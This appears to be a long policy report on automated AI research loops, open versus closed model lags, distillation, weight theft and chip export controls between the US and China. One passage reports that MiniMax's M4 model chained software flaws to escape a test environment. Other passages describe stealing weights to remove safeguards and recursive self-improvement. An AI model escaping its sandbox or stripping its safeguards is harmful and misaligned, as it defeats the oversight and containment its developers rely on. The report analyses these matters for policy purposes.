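The agent first runs the training program unchanged to get a score to beat. The score is the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Suppose it is 0.990. The agent reads the code, decides that the model might learn faster with a higher learning rate (the size of the adjustment it makes after each batch of text), and edits that line. It saves the new version and trains the model for exactly five minutes. If the score falls to 0.987, the agent keeps the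 edit and builds on it, but if the score rises to 0.994, it restores the old version. Either way, it records the result and tries another change, and it continues until somebody stops it.

Five-minute runs allow at most 12 experiments an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night. The default model has 50.3 million parameters and needs about 45 gigabytes of memory, according to the website vibecodehq. That is more than a gaming card has, but a single data-centre chip has enough. Renting one at $3 an hour would cost $24 a night, plus any charge for the agent's language model.

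Almost any university in the world could run this loop, but chance variation can easily look like progress. Suppose the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.002. If an agent tried 100 changes that made no real difference, the best result would still look about 0.005 better than the starting point. Chance variation explained two models' apparent gains in METR's NanoGPT test. Repeating the best runs would expose most false gains, but it would take time the agent could use to test new ideas.

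### ASI-Evolve

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger open system, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes. The system starts with notes on published research. In each round, it looks up relevant notes and its own past results, writes a new program, runs the experiment and adds a short analysis to its records for later rounds.

Their main experiment was a search for better linear attention. A standard Transformer compares every word in a text with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. Linear attention avoids this but usually performs somewhat worse. The system began with about 150 notes from 100 papers and tried to improve on DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

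Over 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 candidate designs. It first trained them as models of about 20 million parameters, then scaled up the promising ones to 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. The researchers trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 times as much text. All five still beat DeltaNet's average of 51.04 across 16 tests, by 0.07 to 0.97 points. Mamba2, a rival human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, which is more than the worst of the five but about a third as much as the best.

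The same group reported this search in 2025 under the name ASI-Arch. The search used about 20,000 chip-hours, a small fraction of what Zoph and Le used, and a well-funded university could afford that much.

The system also searched for training methods better than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning from DeepSeek. After 300 rounds, ten new algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, and three of them clearly improved results in every subject on a model with 14 billion. The best algorithm raised the score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 20% to about 32%, a gain of only three or four correct answers out of 30.

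In a third experiment, the system wrote rules for cleaning a large public collection of training text. Models trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 across 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for models trained on the original and 42.4 for those trained on the best of the other public collections that Xu and colleagues tried. If most software progress comes from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, an open tool that cleans data well could help a country trying to catch up more than one that finds new architectures.

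There are good reasons to discount the architecture results. Part of each design's score in the search came from another language model's opinion of how efficient and innovative the design was. Xu and colleagues warn that the system doesn't write the low-level code that makes a design run fast on a chip, so a higher-quality design could still run more slowly. The comparison was with other linear-attention models, so it doesn't show whether any of the designs would improve on a frontier laboratory's private architecture.

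Xu and colleagues also traced where the ideas in the 105 successful designs came from. Nearly half of the designs drew on published papers, 44.8% drew on the system's own earlier trials, and only 6.6%, or about seven, were new. The system seems much better at combining and refining known ideas than at producing new ones. A follower that relies on such a tool still needs a supply of good papers, and American companies now publish less of their best work.

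### What Chinese companies say they have automated

MiniMax, in Shanghai, has made the most specific claim of any Chinese company. In March 2026 it said its M2.7 model could do 30–50% of its reinforcement-learning researchers' workflow. It also said the model had revised its own agent software over more than 100 rounds and raised its score on internal tests by 30%. The 30–50% figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research, because the two companies were counting different things. Outsiders can't check MiniMax's tests any more easily than Anthropic's. Zhipu's aim of a "fully self-training" model is little guide to how much of its present research is automated.

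Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes AscendGYM in *Import AI 482*. This open benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute tests how well AI can write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese laboratories can't freely buy the best American chips, for which most AI software was written. Kernels suit automation because a computer can quickly check whether one is correct and how fast it runs. Clark thinks the benchmark will help China move towards its own form of recursive self-improvement. It could at least make Huawei's existing chips more useful.

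*The Last AI Built by Humans*, the Chinese roadmap to self-improving AI, had 35 authors, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that part of the interest is in saving money, because each new generation of models costs more to develop. The roadmap sets out five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises:

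1. AI carries out improvements that people have designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model should learn next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts once it is in use.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The levels describe who makes the decisions, not the speed or quality of the research. A Level 1 system that ran ten thousand useful experiments a day would matter far more to a rival than a toy system that rewrites its own search method, though the toy system could qualify for Level 5. Even at Level 5, people can set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto a release.

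The roadmap sorts 491 papers into these levels, with about three-quarters in the first two and 5.9%, or 29 papers, in the fifth. These figures show what researchers have written about. Nobody has yet shown gains that continue from one generation of models to the next, and the roadmap treats this as an open problem. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of work up to 21 November, also grades systems by level. It finds evidence mostly for Level 2, where it puts agents that rewrite their own software, and only experimental evidence for models that edit their own weights.

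### How much depends on the model inside

Autoresearch relies on a language model for all its reasoning, but the user has to supply that model. Most such loops leave the model unchanged. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), people who build software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve something outside the model, such as its instructions, tools or memory. A follower that runs such a loop gets a better agent, but still has to get a better model elsewhere.

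A weak model can make the loop useless. *Dalek* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a program for improving code worked on its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds when it used GPT-4 and fell when it used a weaker model. Much newer models still differ greatly, and Claude Fable 5 had a wide lead over Kimi K3 in Prime Intellect's test.

Some experiments, however, found little advantage in using a more expensive or proprietary model. Srikanth and colleagues' self-rewriting agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, for its research tasks because more expensive models did no better within the same small budget. Xu and colleagues ran ASI-Evolve on a geometry puzzle with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, and got similar scores.

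In all of these tasks, the agent could test ideas cheaply. Suppose 1% of a weak model's ideas work and 5% of a strong model's do. With autoresearch, a five-minute trial costs about 25 cents at $3 an hour, so a useful idea costs $25 with the weak model and $5 with the strong one. Most governments wouldn't notice the difference. If each trial costs $100,000, a useful idea costs $10 million with the weak model and $2 million with the strong one. A better model therefore matters more as experiments get closer to frontier size.

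Srikanth and colleagues used the stronger of their two models, Claude Opus 4.7, to propose changes to their agent, because testing a change cost far more than proposing one. Both models were American and closed, so a Chinese laboratory that lost access to them could not repeat the experiment with the code alone. It would have to substitute an open-weight model, and its results would depend on how good that model was.

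Better software around the model can make up for part of the difference. Huxiu reports that a system called ELITE raised an agent's score on a hard programming benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the model. But some of these gains may be available just from making more attempts. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which agents that rewrote their own software did not consistently beat agents that spent the same budget on more attempts at the task. The rewritten agents also did not improve much on tasks they hadn't practised on.

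More attempts need more chips, and a free tool doesn't reduce the cost of checking whether changes worked. In one set of experiments that Huxiu describes, this checking took 75–94% of the total cost. OpenAI could supply the 20,000 chip-hours of the ASI-Arch search in under a minute if it used all of its estimated computing power.

### Whether gains on small models survive on large ones

Nearly all of this research uses small models, because nobody can afford thousands of experiments on large ones. The research is worth much less to a state if the improvements disappear in large models.

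Some improvements found on small models carry over to larger ones. A 2017 architecture search looked for its building blocks using images 32 pixels wide, then reused them in larger networks. Karpathy left autoresearch running for about two days and reported that it had found about 20 changes that helped. The changes also helped a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a real saving on code an expert had already tuned, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

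ASI-Evolve's results are more mixed. All five architectures that Xu and colleagues tried at 1.3 billion parameters kept some advantage, but one kept only 0.07 points, which is too small to mean much. Of the ten training algorithms that won on the smaller model, only three showed clear gains in every subject on the larger one. The researchers also chose which five architectures to scale up, so the other hundred might have done worse.

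Improvements found with Autoresearch may not carry over to longer training runs or different chips. Its five-minute runs favor changes that help a model learn quickly at the start, and some of these may make no difference, or do harm, after a month of training. Each run also has a fixed time rather than a fixed amount of training, so a faster chip processes more text per run. A change that improves results on an Nvidia chip might therefore worsen them on a slower Huawei one.

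Small experiments can also reject good ideas. Huxiu describes Self-Rewriting, a method in which a model edits its own weights. A model with 27 billion parameters improved by 6.6 points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen, and kept improving for eight rounds. On small models the method did nothing or made them worse. An agent that screened ideas on a 50-million-parameter model would have rejected this one, and its owner would not have learned that it works on larger models.

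The only sure way to find out whether a design works at a larger scale is to test it there, and the compute required rises steeply. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. By that rule, one of ASI-Evolve's final tests took about 6,500 times as much compute as one of its first trials. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) would take about 15,000 times as much compute as that final test. This is why the search could try 1,350 designs at the smallest size, only five at the largest, and none at frontier size.

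Leading laboratories can run more of these large tests and have records of earlier ones. Their staff know which kinds of small-scale gains tend to vanish and how to adjust a method as models grow. Suppose only one in ten methods that work at small scale also helps a frontier model, and a proper test costs $1 million. A follower that picks methods at random would spend $10 million per success on average. If records of past failures let the leader pick correctly half the time, it would spend $2 million. Companies rarely publish their failures, and a downloaded agent doesn't include those records. Chinese laboratories have their own records from training large models, so they are much better placed than a country that is just starting.

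### Who gains from a free tool

The leader can download the same software but may have little use for it. Suppose a leading laboratory has a private research agent and works at three times the old pace. A follower still working at the old pace falls another 24 months of progress behind in a year. If an open agent doubles the follower's pace, it falls only 12 months further behind, so the gap still grows, but half as fast. To stop the gap from growing, the follower would need the same speed-up as the leader, which would require comparable models and enough chips as well as comparable software.

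Openness can help the leader too. Xu and colleagues released all of ASI-Evolve, so American laboratories can take whatever is useful from it while keeping their own agents private. A laboratory with more chips could run the same search at a larger scale and find improvements that the Chinese researchers lacked the compute to look for.

For most countries other than the United States and China, open agents are a cheap way to train researchers, adapt existing models and make them run better on local hardware. These gains could matter a great deal to countries that mostly want to use AI. But a country that can't afford large training runs can't find out which of its agents' discoveries work at the frontier, while China can, at least for its leading laboratories. The tools may therefore do more to keep China close to the United States than to bring other countries close to either.

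## How closely open models follow the frontier, and what stays closed

A follower without a frontier laboratory needs a good model it can download to get much out of a free research agent. Nearly all of China's leading models have been open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI notes that the gap between American and Chinese models has therefore been much the same as the gap between closed and open ones.

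### Where the estimates in months come from

McGuire and colleagues do not explain their figure of seven months, but it matches the average lag Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index and found the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

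IFP bases its estimate of about eight months on historical trends, and a US government test gave the same figure. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Its method treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each question:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

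On CAISI's published scale, a gain of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results made the same model look only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used unpublished questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models work harder at raising their public scores. The private tests are probably the better guide to how well a model can do research, because research problems have no published answers.

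The lag also depends on where the count starts. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. Linear interpolation between the two models gives about seven months. For this reason, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

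Epoch AI's latest estimate from its general index is lower, with open models lagging closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For this estimate, Epoch counted an open model as level unless the closed one was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

### How a few per cent can equal many months

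Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one in March, on a ranking by the company Arena. Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and rates models much as chess federations rate players. Caixin Global (2026) summarised the Index as finding that the gap had largely closed.

If the leader has 1,500 points on Arena's scale, a model 2.7% behind has about 1,460, and users will prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. But the percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, while users would still be expected to prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Users also ask many questions that both models answer well, and their votes then depend on style.

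Easy tests hide differences between models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest. On a harder test, translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. An analyst could therefore report no gap or a gap of 34 points, depending on the test.

Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because it ignores how far the frontier has moved since a closed model first reached the open model's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had just scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in time and 15% behind in score. If Fable 5 had scored 90, the time lag would still have been 3.4 months.

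Percentages from different rankings are not comparable. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put China's gap with the US at 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Stanford's figure of 2.7% is also from 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3%.

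### Whether automation has widened the gap

METR says the acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025, so if open models have fallen further behind since then, that would support the lasting-lead view. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. This one-month increase is smaller than the two-month difference between Epoch AI's two ways of counting.

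The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, found that the gap had narrowed. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks, which, like AI research, involve long stretches of programming and testing. Open models were 6–10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025, but GLM-5.2 was only 4–7 months behind. AISI cautions that this is weak evidence of how quickly open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

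In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some observers to conclude that the US had lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

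Harder tests gave different results, and how far behind China was in July depended a great deal on the task. A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, while the best models did so on an average of 20. In Prime Intellect's test of AI research, Kimi K3 finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol but well behind Fable 5.

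| Source | Latest models or period covered | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | General index, China against US | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, China against US | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index, open against closed | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | June 2026 | Hacking, open against closed | 4–7 months |
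| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open against closed | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking index, open against closed | 6–7 months |

The October figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It is at the top of AISI's range for June, but Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the two figures do not establish a trend. The lag in months has not clearly grown so far, though the lead in capability may have, since the frontier has been moving faster. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

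### Training on a rival's answers

A developer distils a stronger model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller versions of them. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation saves the most compute on hard problems. During reinforcement learning, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries needs 1,000 attempts per success on average, while a stronger model that solves it half the time can supply a worked solution in two. IFP adds that a student much smaller than its teacher learns less from it, so limits on Chinese laboratories' chips also limit what they gain from distillation.

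Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and calls this "systematic industrial espionage". OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The White House science office issued a memo about it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

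In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation by saying that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models. Some such text is hard to avoid now that AI writes so much of the web. Its presence would not explain the thousands of fake accounts, which American companies could document from their own records.

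According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation against Moonshot. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few hacking answers to learn from. But a model that Moonshot had tuned for popular benchmarks would also do well on those and badly on unusual tests, so the results are weak evidence by themselves.

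IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the US lead. That would extend the lead from the eight months IFP estimates to about 15, which implies that distillation removes nearly half of the lead the United States might otherwise have. The companies behind such estimates are best placed to see the activity on their own accounts, but they also want the government to act against their competitors. Chinese laboratories would presumably recover some of the loss by using more compute for reinforcement learning or by distilling open models. Even if the estimate is right, stopping distillation would extend the lead only once, and any further growth would need another cause.

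### Stealing the model itself

A model's weights are numbers stored in files. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. Whoever copied them would have all of the model's abilities, including those its developer had withheld from customers, and could remove its safeguards.

IFP expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing a model capable of fully automated research, because they could use it to train their own models. Most stolen models would be out of date within a year or so, but a research model could help the thief build a replacement, given enough chips. The thief would still lack the laboratory's training data and records of past experiments, unless those were stolen too.

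According to IFP, AI companies currently cannot stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing the weights of frontier models. RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, with the top two meant to hold off the world's most capable cyber forces. It estimates that a data centre secure enough to run frontier models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. The highest figure is about 0.05% of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

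Money is probably not the main obstacle to protecting a model's weights. A model that does research needs access to the laboratory's code, data and training clusters, and hundreds of employees need access to the model. The weights could leak through any of these connections. Strictly isolating the model would slow the research that makes it worth protecting, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to delay.

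### Papers and people

American laboratories now publish less of their best work, but even without taking files, people who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed at large scale. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead ByteDance's AI research, and Tencent later made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Both companies gained someone experienced in judging experiments.

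Automation might reduce how much a departing researcher can take to a rival and increase how much a hacker can learn by copying a laboratory's records. If agents choose and run most of the experiments, employees will know fewer of the details, and more of the laboratory's knowledge will be in the agents' records.

### Models that nobody outside can download

All the measured lags leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true gap between the United States and China could be wider or narrower than the measured one. A country that depends on downloaded models trails the American laboratories by at least the measured gap.

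Other models are available only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners, who used it to find flaws in their software. Its other customers had no model of the same class until Claude Fable 5 came out in June. During those two months a Chinese laboratory could not buy access to Mythos Preview or distil it through ordinary customer accounts.

Companies have a good reason to sell their best models soon, since sales pay for the next training run. But IFP reports that leading AI companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. If a model speeds up a company's research enough, the company may earn more in the long run by using its chips to run the model for research than by selling access. Withholding the model would also prevent competitors from training their own models on its outputs. The company could then sell a weaker model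 and keep its best one for internal research.

### What Chinese laboratories still release

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wrote in May that they seemed to be "moving away from open source" and keeping their best models proprietary. The evidence at the time was mixed. Alibaba had offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as online services, but the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher than either on Epoch AI's index.

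Two of the strongest Chinese models since then have also been open. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, promising to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them under its own licence. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Anthropic's description therefore fitted parts of Alibaba's range better than it fitted the industry.

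By December, however, two Chinese companies, MiniMax and DeepSeek, had begun to delay or limit releases of their most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax found that its new model, M4, could break published encryption schemes and chain software flaws together to escape a test environment. The company left some abilities out of the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most capable models.

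MiniMax's arrangement resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Global Times presents the change as responsible, and the abilities MiniMax describes would justify caution. The companies may also have commercial motives, since Anthropic notes that investors have begun to worry about how Chinese developers will make money from models they give away. A foreign government that downloads M4 will get less than a Chinese institute with MiniMax's approval.

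### A floor under every state

Open weights give every state a minimum level of AI capability that no other government can take away. AISI points out that once people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A country that downloaded Kimi K3 in the summer will still have it even if Moonshot never publishes another model.

Open models are already capable enough to be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Open models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Williams (2026) suggests in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier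 models may be losing ground to these cheaper alternatives.

Running the largest open models still takes some hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Many universities could provide enough chips for one copy, but not for thousands of research agents.

The AI capability available to every country rises only when a company with a very good model decides to publish it, and few companies have one. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing their models, China could stay as close to the United States as before while every country that relied on their releases fell behind. The gap between open and closed models, which until now has been nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States, would then become larger. Analysts who used one gap to estimate the other would miss this change.

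How long Chinese developers take to match Mythos Preview is one test of whether automation is widening the gap. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have wide access to a comparable model by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic released Mythos Preview. MiniMax's account of M4 suggests that this forecast could be about right, and running M4 and Mythos Preview on the same private tests would settle the question. If no Chinese model matches Mythos Preview until the summer of 2027, the lag will have grown to 14 months or more.

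One such result would not be enough, because the lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023 although automated research contributed little over that period. Testers would need to follow several generations of models on unpublished AI research tasks, and date each closed model from the day its laboratory began to use it. They would also need to account for the crackdown on distillation, which could itself lengthen the lag in 2027. The crackdown should raise the lag once and then let it level off, whereas a compounding advantage from automated research should keep raising it, for example from 8 months to 12 and then to 18. If the lag stayed near 8 months while the leading laboratories automated most of their research, that would be strong evidence for the diffusion view.

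## Whether chips decide who gains from automated research

Methods and models can reach a rival within months, but the rival still needs chips to run them. Automation may make a shortage of chips a greater disadvantage, because automated researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, one frontier developer's present chips could support a workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Some of the paper's contributors work for OpenAI and Anthropic, but even if the estimate is far too high, the number of chips a country has would matter more than the number of researchers it has trained.

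### A rival with a tenth of the chips

Under the formula that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, a rival with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace (0.1^0.45). If both countries fully automated research with equally good AI, the rival's labour would also come from its chips. It would then have a tenth of the leader's labour as well as a tenth of the compute, and its pace would fall to 10% of the leader's.

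The rival can't make up for having fewer chips by moving them between agents and experiments, because under the formula every laboratory does best with 55% of its research chips on agents and 45% on experiments, however many it has. The rival's only option is to get more out of each chip.

| Who does the research in both countries | Rival's advantage in efficiency | Rival's pace, as a share of the leader's |
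|---|---|---|
| People | None | 35% |
| People and AI, with equal weight | None | 19% |
| AI | None | 10% |
| AI | Agents cost half as much to run | 15% |
| AI | Agents and experiments both cost half as much | 20% |
| AI | Agents cost a tenth as much to run | 35% |

The rival could match the leader only if its agents and experiments both needed a tenth as much compute as the leader's, and the leader failed to copy the methods that made this possible.

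The 35% figure depends on how well labour can replace compute, which is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and their two models produced opposite results. The rival with human researchers runs at about 48% of the leader's pace if labour replaces compute easily (a ρ of 0.5), but at about 20% if it replaces compute badly (a ρ of −1). Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports an offhand guess by a researcher on Google's Gemini team that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster, which also implies about 20%.

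The 10% figure holds for any value of ρ, because a rival with a tenth of both inputs has them in the same ratio as the leader. But it assumes that ten times the chips produce ten times the progress. If agents duplicated so much of one another's work that ten times the chips produced only four times the progress, the rival would advance at 25% of the leader's pace.

The rival would also do better if people still had to do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of required tasks, some of which only people can do. Extra agents would then have to wait for people, so a tenfold advantage in chips would help less than the table suggests.

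These figures cover only the improvements each country finds for itself. A rival that progressed at 35% of the leader's pace and learned nothing from abroad would fall nearly eight months of progress further behind every year. Chinese laboratories haven't fallen behind that quickly, which suggests that they get much of their progress from published methods, distillation and other outside sources.

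Copying the leader's methods doesn't make up for having fewer chips, however. Suppose the rival had a tenth of the leader's chips but got every new method on the same day. It could run as many agents as the leader runs today only once methods had become ten times more efficient, and by then the leader would be running ten times as many. Reaching that point would take about two years if efficiency tripled annually, or one year if it rose tenfold, and less if the rival was also adding chips.

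### How China gets more computing power than it makes

IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power each country can use. It based the second figure on research it had not yet published. For every 100 units of computing power American companies have, Chinese companies would use ten, of which Chinese factories would supply one or two. On that rough calculation, China gets 80–90% of its AI computing power from chips made elsewhere, and IFP describes four routes by which it does so.

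The US government approves some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its current Blackwell line. In a collection with colleagues, McGuire writes that allowing such sales could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. IFP adds that because chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one an American organisation can't use.

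Smugglers also bring restricted chips into China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of them have reached the country (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). In one case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Chinese companies may get some chips from foreign factories through intermediaries. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture chips that other companies design, and a customer in a third country may be a front for a Chinese company. IFP says the United States has rules against this but chooses not to enforce them.

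Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. Anthropic notes that American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

Moonshot is the most prominent disputed case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it had bought servers with GB300 chips, from the Blackwell line, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). IFP repeats the White House's claim without the word "likely". Kratsios said Moonshot had broken export rules, but if renting is legal, only buying the servers would clearly break them. He also accused Moonshot of distillation but presented no evidence that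 Kimi K3 contained Claude Fable 5's outputs, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

In November Bloomberg reported on financing documents that show Moonshot agreeing in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. The owner of the servers describes itself as a drone distributor, and it bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained an American export licence.

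The deal covers only 256 chips, assuming the usual eight per server, so its price is more informative than its quantity. Bloomberg estimated the price was about 350% above the American rate. A laboratory that paid this much for all its chips would get less than a quarter of the computing power that an American competitor got for the same money. Controls may therefore slow a rival's research even if smugglers can evade them.

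It is hard to know how well the controls work. They succeed only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect when a middleman passes it on, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

National chip totals are also a poor measure of research capacity. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If American laboratories got 30% of their country's chips and Chinese laboratories got 60% of theirs, a tenfold gap between the countries would be a fivefold gap between their laboratories. Fully automated Chinese laboratories would then run at 20% of the American pace instead of 10%.

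### Chinese chips and Chinese electricity

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. An analysis of both companies' product plans, which Anthropic cited in May 2026, forecast that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would grow by half if Nvidia's tripled over that year.

These shares correspond to gaps of 25-fold and 50-fold. Adding Google's and Amazon's chips would widen the gap and adding other Chinese makers' chips would narrow it, so IFP's range is plausible. But product plans may not match actual production. Adam Segal, writing in McGuire and colleagues' collection, warns that Chinese chip producers may understate or overstate their breakthroughs, because they face pressure at home to succeed and scrutiny from foreign governments that want to hold them back.

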